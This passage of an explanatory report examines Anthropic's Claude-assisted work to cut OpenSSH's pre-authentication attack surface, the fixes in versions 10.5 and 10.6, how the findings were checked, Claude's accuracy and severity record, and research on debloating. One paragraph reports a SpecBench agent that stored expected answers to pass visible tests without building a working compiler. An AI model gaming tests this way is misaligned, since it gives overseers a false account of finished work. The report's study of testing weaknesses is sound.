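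Leaving a feature off by default normally protects servers from flaws in it, as another repair in version 10.4 shows. The maintainers fixed a flaw that could have let a client disrupt the server before logging in, but only if the administrator had turned on GSSAPI authentication, a login method that some large organisations use with central accounts. GSSAPI authentication is also off by default, so a stranger could not reach the flaw on a server with default settings. If the ML-DSA-44 code had contained a similar flaw, leaving the algorithm off would not have protected the server.

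The published accounts don't mention any vulnerability in the 4,500 lines, and these may have been better than most new code. *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* (rueda, 2026), an article in a journal about OpenBSD, whose developers write OpenSSH, reproduces a list of source files that includes "libcrux-mlkem-mldsa.c". Libcrux is a cryptographic library whose developers use mathematical proof to rule out certain errors in parts of it. If much of the exposed code came from Libcrux, a memory error was less likely, though the proofs don't cover all the code around it.

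OpenSSH had also limited the harm that such an error could do. In the notes for *release 10.0*, the maintainers describe moving the login code into its own program, sshd-auth, to isolate "the crucial pre-authentication attack surface". An attacker who took over that program would still have had to break out of it. A gate makes it less likely that an attacker reaches a flaw at all, so the maintainers had reason to want both the separation and the gate.

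Anthropic argues that finding needless exposure even in the carefully audited OpenSSH shows the technique's value. This is partly right, but the 4,500 lines were released at most five weeks before the first fix, so earlier audits of releases could not have covered them. Auditors could have examined the order of the steps if it predated the new scheme, but the order would have seemed less important when it exposed less code. The case is better evidence that a new feature can unintentionally widen a well-maintained program's attack surface.

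### Two rounds of repairs

Anthropic reported the exposure to the maintainers and supplied patches. Version 10.5 followed on 11 August, 36 days after version 10.4. If Claude worked from the finished July release, the analysis, report and first repair were all completed within those 36 days.

In version 10.5, sshd compares a key's type with the allowed algorithms before parsing the key. OpenSSH's maintainers wrote that this removes "at least some" of the parsing and verification code from a stranger's reach. They were right to qualify the claim, because Claude then found two gaps.

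One issue was that a client could misrepresent the type of its key. A check that relies on the type the client reports can't be trusted before login, when the client could be anyone.

The other concerned certificates. Instead of copying every employee's key to every server, an organisation can set up a certificate authority to sign each key and tell its servers to trust keys that carry the authority's signature. A certificate therefore involves two algorithms, one for the employee's key and one for the authority's signature. In version 10.5, sshd could still run signature verification code while processing a certificate before it had made the relevant checks against its settings.

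Anthropic and the maintainers closed both gaps in version 10.6, released on 6 October, by putting checks inside the parser. OpenSSH now stops processing any key that fails a check. The table shows a simplified order of events in each version.

| Step | Version 10.4 | Version 10.5 | Version 10.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the key | Receive the key | Receive the key |
| 2 | Parse it, and verify the signature on any certificate | Check the key type that the client gives | Read the type encoded in the key and check it |
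| 3 | Check whether the settings allow it | Parse the key, and verify the signature on any certificate | For a certificate, check the authority's signing algorithm |
| 4 | Continue the login | Make the remaining checks and continue the login | Process the rest of the key and continue the login |

The parser has to read the encoded type anyway, so a check at that point can use the key itself instead of the client's description of it. However, sshd still has to parse every key far enough to find its type, even if that type isn't permitted. Unauthenticated clients can still reach this parsing code, so the maintainers have to get it right, but it is far easier to review than 4,500 lines.

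It isn't clear who wrote the incomplete version. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic supplied patches, while the August release notes credit Rohlf with suggesting the change, which may mean the maintainers wrote their own code. Either way, whoever wrote it knew the purpose of the check but put it in a place where it didn't fully work. The gaps were found only because someone examined the program again after the repair.

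Rearranging code can also break it. The August notes list two faults that the maintainers introduced in version 10.4 while reorganising the code that reads sshd's settings. One broke the names of the GSSAPI options, and the other made sshd reject a setting in places where it was valid. These faults were unrelated to Anthropic's proposal, but they help explain why maintainers of an important program might hesitate to move a check that appears to work.

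### What fell by a fifth

According to Help Net Security, the changes in version 10.6 cut the OpenSSH code reachable before authentication by roughly a fifth in a default build. TechRadar says more loosely that some 20% of the code is out of reach of clients that have not logged in, which could be read as a fifth of all the code in OpenSSH. Help Net Security's narrower version makes more sense, because unauthenticated clients could never reach much of OpenSSH, such as the tool that makes keys.

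Neither account explains what Anthropic counted to get "roughly a fifth". It could have been lines, functions or the pieces of compiled code that ran during a test, and each could give a different percentage. If the reduction consisted entirely of the 4,500 lines, strangers could reach about 22,500 lines before the change and 18,000 after it. On the same assumption, if "roughly a fifth" covers anything from 18% to 22%, the earlier total was between about 20,500 and 25,000 lines.

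It is also unclear from the accounts whether the comparison was with version 10.4 or version 10.5, though the two might have produced similar totals. Version 10.5 stopped clients that described their keys accurately from reaching the ML-DSA-44 code, but a count of reachable code also has to include whatever a client can reach by describing its keys falsely.

The settings matter much more, because version 10.6 turned on the post-quantum signature algorithm, as Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026) reports. The maintainers also dropped a suffix from the algorithm's name that had marked it as OpenSSH's own extension. Anyone who had made keys with the experimental version must replace or remove them.

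On a server that permits ML-DSA-44 keys, the new check lets them through, so strangers can reach at least the code that parses them. The server has to allow this if employees are going to log in with such keys, so the exposure is no longer needless by the standard of Anthropic's study. But the improvement was supposed to come from putting code out of strangers' reach, and on such a server they can still reach much of that code.

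This is hard to reconcile with a reduction of a fifth "in a default build". Anthropic may have measured the effect of the new checks while the algorithm was still off, perhaps by adding them to an earlier version. That would be consistent with the phrase, because a build is a compiled program and the same build can run with different settings. If so, the figure fairly measures what the checks can do but overstates what a firm gains by installing version 10.6 without changing any settings.

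Or the figure may already allow for the algorithm being on, and the checks closed off enough other code to make up a fifth. That seems less likely, because most servers need to accept the common key types, so a check on key types leaves their parsers open. The check on certificates could have closed off more, including code that verifies ML-DSA-44 signatures, but the accounts don't give separate figures for the two checks.

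A later release complicates the certificate part of the answer. *Accepted openssh 1:10.6p2-1~bpo13+1 (amd64 source) into stable-backports* (2026), a notice from the Linux distribution Debian, lists the changes in version 10.6p2, which came out in November. One of them adds the ML-DSA-44 scheme to the algorithms that a certificate authority may use. So for about a month, sshd permitted employees' keys of this type but apparently not certificates that an authority had signed with it. Some of the verification code may have been unreachable to strangers during that month and reachable again afterwards.

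None of these sources settles the question. The figure supports the claim that well-placed checks can make a large share of sshd's exposed code unreachable when ML-DSA-44 is off, but it doesn't establish that a server running version 10.6 with default settings exposes a fifth less code than it did in July.

The changes certainly affect what happens when an administrator excludes a key type. If the accountancy firm removes ML-DSA-44 from the lists of permitted algorithms, sshd should now refuse such keys before processing them. In July, removing it would still have left the code exposed. Few firms will want to remove it, because it protects against quantum computers, but the same checks apply to any other key type that an administrator excludes.

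### The word "none" in Match blocks

Version 10.6 contains another fix that involved Claude. An sshd settings file can include Match blocks, groups of settings that apply only to certain users or connections. The accountancy firm could use one to give its outside bookkeeper different rules from its own staff.

Some settings take a file name, or "none" if there is no file. One of these, AuthorizedPrincipalsFile, names a file listing the identities that sshd will accept in a certificate when someone logs in to an account. OpenSSH's maintainers explain that if a Match block overrode such a setting with "none", sshd treated the word as a file name. If an administrator at the firm had written "none" for the bookkeeper, expecting to switch the list off, sshd would have looked for a file called "none" instead.

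The practical effect would depend on the setting and on whether a file of that name existed. In some cases sshd may only have refused a certificate that it should have accepted, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous. The maintainers still listed the fix under "Security", which is reasonable because the bug made the server misread its access rules.

The fault resembles the configuration interactions in the October study. "None" was a documented way to disable these settings, and Match blocks are meant for overriding a setting for one user, but combining the two caused the fault. It doesn't appear in the press accounts of the 493 issues, so it's unclear whether it is one of them.

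Match blocks had caused other problems that year. Version 10.5 fixed two settings that sshd had failed to apply inside them. ChannelTimeout closes parts of a connection that have been idle too long, and RekeyLimit controls how often the two computers replace their encryption keys. If an administrator had tightened either setting for the bookkeeper alone, the change would have had no effect. The release notes list both fixes under "Bugfixes" and don't credit anyone outside the project with finding the bugs.

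### What the credits reveal

The August notes and the entries for the October security fixes credit Rohlf or Anthropic three times:

| Change | Version | Section of the notes | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a key's type before parsing it | 10.5 | Bugfixes | "Suggested by Christopher Paul Rohlf of Anthropic" |
| Fix memory errors in the key-making tool | 10.5 | Bugfixes | "From Christopher Paul Rohlf at Anthropic" |
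| Handle "none" correctly in Match blocks | 10.6 | Security | "With Chris Rohlf in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" |

Only the last of these mentions Claude, but Help Net Security also attributes the first finding to Claude. People who write release notes credit contributors as a courtesy and don't try to divide the work exactly between an engineer and the model the engineer used.

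Judging by the section headings, the maintainers seem to have regarded this work as a sensible precaution rather than a vulnerability fix. They filed the check on key types as a bug fix, and the parser checks that completed it don't appear among the security entries for version 10.6. This agrees with Anthropic's description of the findings in the gated projects as not immediately exploitable on their own.

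Anthropic was also one contributor among many. The security sections for versions 10.5 and 10.6 have 14 entries in total, and only the one for the "none" repair credits Anthropic. Others came from independent researchers, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a security team at the technology company Tencent. An automated tool called the Swival Security Scanner led to two of the eight security fixes in version 10.4. Almost all of these people and tools looked for individual faults, and they kept finding them while Anthropic and the maintainers worked on the checks.

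Still, the maintainers accepted the main proposal, and then a more thorough version of it. They could have refused on the grounds that the algorithm was experimental, that nobody had found a flaw in it, and that they were about to turn it on anyway. The change also meant altering the login code of a program that people rely on to reach remote machines, and a mistake in that code could lock out legitimate users.

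The proposal had some advantages that others may lack. The maintainers ask for analysis and fixes with AI-made reports, and Anthropic supplied patches. A security engineer was available to work through a second round with the maintainers. People who used a permitted key lost nothing from the change. A proposal to remove an old login method that a few customers still need would be harder to accept, however good the analysis.

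Anthropic also chose which of the 25 projects to present. A company has an incentive to pick a famous program whose maintainers were receptive, so the outcome at OpenSSH is weak evidence of how often other maintainers will agree to similar changes. The maintainers of a smaller project might not have time for two rounds of changes, or might disagree that the exposure was needless.

### When the new checks reach a server

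Changes in a release help only the people who install it. Debian accepted version 10.6p2 into its stable backports on 3 December 2026, nearly two months after version 10.6 came out. Backports are newer versions of programs that administrators can choose to install. Otherwise, Debian's stable edition mostly keeps its original versions, with fixes for serious flaws.

Debian's current stable release dates from 2025, before OpenSSH 10.4. If the accountancy firm uses it without backports, its server has probably never contained the ML-DSA-44 code, so the exposure that Claude found never affected it. The server also lacks the new checks. Distributors tend to copy urgent security fixes into older versions, but they are less likely to copy a precaution that the maintainers listed as a bug fix, so the firm may not get the checks until it next upgrades its operating system.

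By then ML-DSA-44 may be in everyday use. rueda reports that on 3 December the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller made the combined ML-DSA-44 and Ed25519 scheme the first preference for signatures in the development version. Root.cz's *OpenSSH mění výchozí klíče na ECDSA NIST P-384* describes this as a response to warnings from American companies and government bodies that the move to quantum-resistant cryptography must speed up. The change will reach most users with the next OpenSSH release. Code that was experimental and off by default in July will then be the server's preferred way of signing, and most firms will no longer realistically be able to stop untrusted users from reaching it.

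The checks may be more useful for later algorithms. On 4 December, Miller added support for a scheme that pairs ML-DSA-87, a stronger relative of ML-DSA-44, with another established algorithm, and noted that it was "Not yet enabled by default". ML-DSA-44 was not enabled by default in July either. This time, if the checks work as described, a stranger who connects to a server with default settings should not be able to reach the code that handles the new keys.

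## How Claude's findings were checked

OpenSSH's maintainers reviewed Claude's findings in their program and changed their code in response. For most of the other findings, the public evidence is a description of the checks Anthropic had Claude run on its own work.

### From a trace to a tested gate

Help Net Security reports that Claude first confirms a finding with an execution trace, a record of which parts of a program ran while it handled a particular input. For example, a trace from a test copy of sshd with default settings would show whether the ML-DSA-44 code ran before anyone had logged in.

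A trace is better evidence than Claude's reading of the source code, because it records what happened, whereas a model that only reads the code may overlook a check in another file that stops the input. One trace is enough to prove that code is reachable, but a trace that doesn't reach the code doesn't prove it unreachable, because a different input might reach it.

When a setting switches off a protection, the evidence is a missing check in the trace. For example, if a server in the unnamed project with the 21-year-old conflict has both of the conflicting certificate options on and a client connects without a certificate, the trace would lack the certificate check that should be there.

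Claude's next step depends on the kind of finding. If the default settings expose code that serves no purpose under those settings, Claude writes a gate, builds a modified copy of the program, and runs both the original and the copy through the project's own tests and a black-box regression suite. The suite checks whether things that used to work still do, judging the program only by its behaviour from the outside. Both versions must give identical results.

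That requirement is sensible for needless exposure. A stranger who offers sshd a key of a forbidden type should get the same refusal whether or not sshd parses the key first. If a test gives a different result, somebody may have been relying on the code, and perhaps the exposure wasn't needless. The comparison therefore partly checks the finding as well as the repair.

A person reviews any gate that would change the program's behaviour under other settings. For example, the accountancy firm might have turned on an old login method that is off by default, and a gate that blocks the method for everyone else must still let the firm use it.

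For the other two kinds of finding, Claude proposes changes such as moving a check earlier, enforcing the order of messages in a protocol, or rejecting settings that conflict. Not all of these repairs can be judged by whether the program gives the same results as before, since a repaired certificate check, for example, should reject clients that the original accepted. Help Net Security describes comparing the repaired program with the original only for findings about default settings, so it is less clear how Claude tests the other repairs.

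Anthropic has packaged these techniques as a skill, a reusable set of instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of task, and intends to use it in OSS Scanner. A skill makes the work more consistent, since the procedure no longer depends on how an engineer phrases a request. However, if the procedure contains a mistake, Claude would repeat it in every project it scans.

Anthropic says that Claude can also compare a server's logs with its settings to find features that nobody uses, such as old protocols and dashboards. If six months of logs at the accountancy firm contained no logins by an old method, the administrator would have a decent reason to switch it off. (The logs might miss a method that one client's software uses only once a year, at tax time.)

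### What identical results leave out

Identical results in the comparison show only that a gate hasn't broken anything the tests cover, because a gate that did nothing would also pass. Showing that the gate closes anything off takes another trace, from the modified copy, and that trace covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

The first repair to OpenSSH, in version 10.5, could have passed both checks, because it worked for any client that described an ordinary key accurately. A tester would have had to misdescribe a key or present a certificate to reveal its two gaps. Whether that repair went through the full procedure isn't public, but Claude found the gaps later, which suggests that finished repairs are worth checking again.

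Tests also miss faults in behaviour that nobody thought to test. OpenSSH's maintainers broke two settings while reorganising code for version 10.4 and released it with both broken, presumably because no test covered them. Claude's comparison uses the same project tests, so it could miss a similar mistake unless the black-box suite caught it.

Settings make the problem much worse, because an average project has roughly 680 options and nobody can test a gate under every combination of them. Claude must therefore rely largely on reading the code to decide whether a gate would change behaviour under another configuration. If it misses such an effect, the gate won't go to a person for that reason. Maintainers would still see the proposed change before accepting it, but without a warning about whom it affects.

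Ordinary testing can miss many bugs, as another Anthropic project shows. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs with huge numbers of generated inputs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the work uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs, including some that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

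A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, so the same method could in principle show that a key of a forbidden type never reaches its parser. But the proofs covered only fairly simple, single-threaded programs running in a model of Linux. Proving this for a server like sshd would be harder because it divides its work between several programs.

Who writes the tests also matters. Claude's comparison is a differential test, which gives two versions of a program the same input and looks for differences. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends differential tests as one way for AI agents to check their work with evidence. This matters to the team because Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code.

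However, an agent that can see the tests may pass them without doing the job. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* describes an extreme case from a research project called SpecBench. An agent that was meant to write a working compiler instead produced 2,900 lines of code that stored the expected answers. The code passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of those the researchers had held back.

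That failure is unlikely here, because Claude starts with a working program and makes a small change to it. The more realistic worry is that Claude could forget the same case in both the gate and the black-box suite if it wrote both. The press accounts don't make clear whether it did. Republic World suggests removing a check on purpose to see whether the tests fail, which is a useful safeguard because a suite that still passes without the gate can't show that the gate works.

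### Whether anyone else checked the 493

None of the press accounts mentions an outside review of all 493 findings. Constantin quotes Halvar Flake, a well-known security researcher, in favour of attack surface reduction, but his comment is about the method, not the findings. Maintainers of other projects may have examined their own issues privately.

Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work, because they don't know which programs to run. Khlaaf complained that Anthropic made it hard for experts to independently check the claims in an earlier announcement. That complaint applies here too, although Anthropic has a good reason to protect projects with problems that haven't been fixed.

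In a later study of logic bugs, where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, Anthropic again relied on a language model for much of the checking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model verified findings and removed duplicates, which left 316 bugs beyond the ones the researchers had set out to find, all in old versions of the programs. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, which gives those findings some outside confirmation. Anthropic was still reporting the other 127.

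### Claude's record on vulnerability reports

The closest outside evidence on accuracy comes from Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities. Six security firms reproduce Claude's findings and decide whether each is a real bug. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, also examined a sample from OSS Scanner before it launched.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Real bugs | Share |
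|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms, up to May 2026 | 1,900 | 1,726 | 90.8% |
| Outside firms, up to 2 November 2026 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 94.2% |
| OSS Scanner trial | 97 | 96 | 99.0% |

The November figures include the earlier ones. If Anthropic didn't revise the older results, the firms confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed after May.

These good results cover only the roughly one in six of Claude's 37,966 candidates that the firms have reviewed, and Anthropic gives priority to those that seem most serious. Echo, a security company that analysed the May figures, thought the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate might mainly reflect the quality of the best candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, about 57% of all candidates would be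 real.

Duplicates also count as real bugs in the rate, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, after discovering that many findings were duplicates of its own earlier ones.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* reports that testers in the OSS Scanner trial assessed 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical by the scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. A maintainer would therefore have learned something new from about 88% of the reports. It is encouraging that only one finding was invalid, but with a sample this small, the true rate of invalid findings could plausibly be as high as 5%.

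By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. It sent 3,225 of them (63%) directly, without the independent check by outside firms. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, which are reports of problems that aren't real. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings because they want them sooner.

Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087, or about 12%, up from about 6% in May, when they had fixed 97 of 1,596. The other 88% were not necessarily mistaken. SecurityWeek reported in the spring that Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: many reports were recent, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the load on people who were already overworked.

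The first reason has weakened since May, although the November total still includes reports that maintainers had only just received. The third reason is probably more important now. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, which left about 1,450 still without a reply.

### How serious Claude thinks its findings are

Claude is much less reliable at judging how serious a bug is. Echo examined the 27 published findings that had CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. It compared the severity ratings given by the model, Claude Mythos Preview, with later ratings from maintainers and independent scoring.

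| Severity | Claude's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The two ratings differed in 14 of the 27 cases. Claude's was too high in 13 of them and too low in one, a flaw in the command-line tool jq.

Twenty-seven findings are too few to give a precise error rate, but a larger sample points the same way. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and that either the outside firms or Anthropic had reviewed. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real bugs but only 1,094 as high or critical. So 91% of the findings were real, while 62% were both real and as serious as Claude had thought. (The number of real bugs that reviewers downgraded happens to be 493, which has nothing to do with the October study.)

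Claude rated a memory error in OpenSSH critical, the highest of four levels, according to Anthropic's public record of the bug, *ANT-2026-T6EKK5DB*. Calif, the security firm that reviewed the bug, confirmed that it was real but rated it low, the bottom level. The record doesn't include a rating from OpenSSH's maintainers.

According to that record, Anthropic logged the finding on 26 March 2026, and the maintainers received it 43 days later. They replied the next day and released a fix 22 days after the report, about half the time it had taken for the finding to reach them.

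Two of Echo's cases help explain why Claude tends to overrate bugs. In Temporal Server, which companies use to run long automated tasks, Claude described an attacker taking control of other users' work and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Claude also gave a critical rating to a flaw in MinIO, a storage program, though an attacker would need the most powerful account's credential and could then only read data. An outside firm rated that flaw high, and the maintainers rated it medium.

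In both cases Claude found a real bug but overestimated how easily an outsider could exploit it. Source code often doesn't show who holds which credential or which parts of a network trust each other. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may judge better, but the published comparison covers only the earlier one.

### Why these rates do not carry over

The 94.2% doesn't apply to the 493 issues, partly because the two kinds of finding count as correct under different rules. The dashboard counts a real bug as a true positive even if strangers can't normally reach the code. But if Claude reported that same code as needlessly exposed to strangers, the finding would be wrong.

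The evidence also differs, because a reviewer can often confirm a memory error by running a demonstration that crashes the program, but no demonstration can show that nobody needs a piece of code.

The severity results are more relevant than the accuracy rate in one respect, because they show that Claude has misjudged what an attacker must already have, and an exposure finding depends on a similar judgement about who can reach the code. But the checks in the October study should catch many such mistakes. If code runs in a test where nobody has logged in, an attacker doesn't need a credential to reach it. Such a test doesn't show whether the deployment needs the code.

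In Anthropic's study of logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 often failed to infer from the code which rule a program should obey, but when told the rule, it almost always recognised where the program broke it. The researchers gave the model old versions of four programs, with 21 known bugs between them. It found 11 of the bugs without being told the rule and 20 when the researchers supplied it.

The rule behind an exposure finding, such as "strangers should never reach this parser", is often unwritten too. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment measured how many bugs the model missed, not how often it raised false alarms. Still, the result suggests that Claude would do better if maintainers told it what each feature is for.

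The choice of model also makes a large difference. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the newer models' success may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without the code, they recalled most of those that were public by 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, starts its AI-assisted audits by working out what the code is meant to do. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), GitHub security researcher Peter Stöckli explains that the agent first lists a program's components and entry points and, for most of them, what the developers intended. A library's purpose may be to run commands, so a function that runs them is a vulnerability only if the library wasn't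 meant to do so, and that vulnerability is exploitable only if untrusted data can reach it.

The error rate for the 493 findings could also be lower than the rate for vulnerabilities. The effect of two conflicting settings is easy to demonstrate, and few maintainers would argue that software set to require certificates should accept clients without them. Disagreements about whether code is unneeded are probably more common.

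### What maintainers make of AI reports

OpenSSH's maintainers write in their notes for version 10.6 that many AI reports turn out to have no security impact in a realistic threat model (a set of assumptions about who might attack and what they can already do). They still welcome the reports, especially when a person has sorted and analysed them and when they include tests and proposed fixes.

The first half of that statement is consistent with the severity figures, since a real bug may matter little once a maintainer considers who could exploit it. The second half supports the procedure in the October study, because examining a trace and a tested gate takes a maintainer less effort than working out from a description whether a problem exists.

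The maintainers have moved to more frequent releases, which they describe as a policy "for now". Users get fixes sooner but have more upgrades to install.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation is more enthusiastic. Arapov called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as people's reports and sometimes better. Arapov most valued a working exploit, because an engineer can use it to verify the report at once. Attack surface reports will seldom include one, because the exposed code may have no flaw to exploit, so the engineer has to think about what the code is for.

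In the spring, curl's creator, Stenberg, regarded the excitement about Anthropic's Mythos as mostly marketing and saw no evidence that the model found notably more problems than earlier tools did. Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* reports that the model had found one security bug in curl, a minor one. One carefully maintained program is a small sample, and Claude's later results are much stronger, but Khlaaf also asked for a comparison with earlier tools.

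Even accurate reports take time to deal with. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* notes that developers must go through each submission to separate dangerous weaknesses from harmless bugs, and that the rate of security reports to curl had doubled in a year. GitHub's researchers try to take on this work themselves. Stöckli says that a person validates every report before sending it, answers the maintainers' questions and helps test the fix. Stöckli thinks this contributes to the researchers' 95% fix rate.

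OSS Scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. Projects that join receive Claude's findings sooner but without human review, and these unchecked reports don't start the 90-day countdown to publication that otherwise puts pressure on maintainers.

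This arrangement may work better for attack surface findings than for vulnerabilities. An outside firm can confirm a memory error on a maintainer's behalf, but it can't easily tell whether anyone still uses an old login method. OSS Scanner also lets maintainers tell Claude in advance which inputs to treat as potentially malicious and how to rate severity, so they could supply some of the information missing from the source code. When Claude sets a gate aside for human review, the maintainer will often be the best person to decide, but may be a volunteer with a long queue of other reports.

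## Whether putting code out of reach makes software safer

Constantin reports that Halvar Flake endorsed the method, saying, "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." Taken literally, this understates the value of patching, which reliably closes known flaws. The quotation comes without supporting figures.

Other practitioners hold a milder version of the same view. SC Media's *Reducing Attack Surface & Evaluating Efficiency in Agents* ranks removing code among the best security steps, followed by turning off uncommon features and very old protocols by default. These are notes to a podcast that isn't about Anthropic's study.

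No named critic seems to have objected to the study. That is weak evidence in its favour, because it came out less than seven weeks ago and outsiders can't identify the projects to repeat the work. menow.fr comes closest to an objection, warning that reducing exposure is only worthwhile if legitimate users can still do everything they are supposed to.

Better evidence comes from research on debloating, which means removing code that a program's users don't need. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 70 articles on the subject, going back to 2013.

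### Experiments on removing code

The most encouraging results come from PHP web applications. In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) recorded which code each application ran while handling a large set of user requests, then removed the rest. This could make the applications 46% smaller, and it removed tens of previously reported vulnerabilities.

*Minimalist* (Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues, 2023) analysed the source code instead, which avoids slowing down the server to record what it does. The paper tested 12 versions of four popular applications with 45 recent vulnerabilities between them. Its tool cut the applications' size by an average of 18% and removed 38% of the vulnerabilities, or about 17. If the vulnerabilities had been spread evenly through the code, the tool would have removed about eight.

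These experiments support Rohlf's central claim, since the researchers removed flaws by asking what users needed, without looking for mistakes. But Brown and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence. They argue that patching a known flaw usually takes less work and is safer than debloating. They also cite one tool that removed some old vulnerabilities but brought back others, and another that removed vulnerabilities only from library functions the program never called. They therefore did not count removed vulnerabilities in their own comparison.

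Their objection is a good reason not to rank tools by the number of known vulnerabilities they remove, but it is weaker against the general claim. Every known vulnerability was once unknown, so an old version of a program is a reasonable stand-in for a current one whose flaws nobody has found yet.

### What the tools broke

Brown and colleagues ran ten debloating tools on 20 programs, from small file utilities to the web server nginx. On the medium- and high-complexity programs, only 22% of attempts produced a program that could pass a performance test.

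Across all the programs, 90 debloated versions passed that test. Further testing found errors or crashes in 25 of them, and another 39 still had features that the tools should have removed. The remaining 26 were 13% of all attempts. In 20 of them, the tool had removed only library code that the program never used. In the other six, it had removed features that some users need and others don't, which is the harder problem and the one that OpenSSH's ML-DSA-44 code posed.

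Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, investigated why the tools fail. They trimmed 11 programs by hand, keeping only one function in each, and used the results to check the tools' output. Two researchers trimmed each program independently, and their results were very similar. They could remove about 46% of the lines on average, but the share ranged from 8% to 64% depending on the program and the function they kept.

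They then compared seven tools with the answer key. (They examined an eighth, RAZOR, only by inspecting its output, because it works on compiled programs.)

| Tool | How it decides what to keep | Needed code wrongly removed | Unneeded code left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | Runs tests | 73% of lines | 10% of lines |
| Blade | Runs tests | 71% of lines | 9% of lines |
| Cov | Runs tests | 55% of lines | 24% of lines |
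| CovA | Runs tests and analyses the code | 29% of lines | 57% of lines |
| Trimmer | Analyses the code | 6% of functions | 66% of functions |
| LMCAS | Analyses the code | 5% of functions | 85% of functions |
| OCCAM | Analyses the code | 0% of functions | 80% of functions |

The tools that relied on tests removed most of the unneeded code, but they also removed much of the code the program needed. Tests rarely run the code that handles a failing disk or stops two threads from changing the same data at once, so these tools marked it as unneeded.

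Blade's most dramatic failure was with rm, the standard command for deleting files. Blade removed a guard that makes rm skip the entries for the current and parent directories. When Blade then ran its tests, the damaged program deleted a directory of basic system programs and crashed the whole process. Bilal and colleagues conclude that passing tests can't show that removing a guard is safe, because a guard usually has no visible effect until something goes wrong.

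*Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) attributes such failures to the tools' lack of understanding. A tool guided only by tests produces a program that handles those tests but may no longer do what its users want. The paper proposes using language models because they have learned from huge amounts of code and may recognise what a feature is for. Anthropic's study relies on the same ability in much stronger models.

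### Gates and privilege separation

A gate leaves the code behind it intact, so it should avoid many of these failures. CovA trimmed the compression program gzip so that it would only decompress files, but left fragments of the compression code. Trying to compress a file with the trimmed program could delete the original without producing a compressed copy. A gate in front of the complete feature would have blocked the request.

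However, deletion offers some protection that a gate doesn't, because an attacker who gets past a gate finds all the code still there. Christopher Frenz's project at OWASP therefore favors removal. Help Net Security reports that Frenz borrowed an order of preference from reliability engineering: remove an attack path if possible, restrict it if not, and rely on monitoring only for what remains. A gate is a restriction, so it is the second choice.

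OpenSSH's developers introduced another form of restriction, privilege separation, in 2002. They divided sshd so that the part handling data from strangers runs with very few rights, while a separate part keeps the powers needed to log someone in and accepts only certain requests. They extended this division in version 10.0 by moving the login code into sshd-auth.

Because privilege separation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw, it can protect code that has to stay exposed, which a gate can't.

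### What to measure instead of lines

One objection to the reported one-fifth reduction in OpenSSH's exposed code is that the amount of code is a poor measure of risk. A hundred lines that parse untrusted data may be more dangerous than a thousand that write log messages.

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2005) compares versions of a system by their methods, channels and data instead of counting lines of code or bugs. At the accountancy firm, a channel might be the network connection sshd listens on, a method might be a routine that handles what arrives over it, and the data might include a file that an outsider can change.

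A count of channels would show no improvement from OpenSSH's repairs, because strangers can still connect and send keys in version 10.6, just as they could in 10.4. The repairs reduced the amount of code that a stranger's key can trigger.

Counting reusable code fragments has also misled researchers. An attacker who exploits a memory error often can't run new code directly, and instead strings together fragments already in the program. Many debloating papers treat fewer fragments as better security. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, showed that a tool can remove a large share of them without limiting what an attacker can build from the rest. Debloating sometimes introduced new fragments that were more useful to an attacker.

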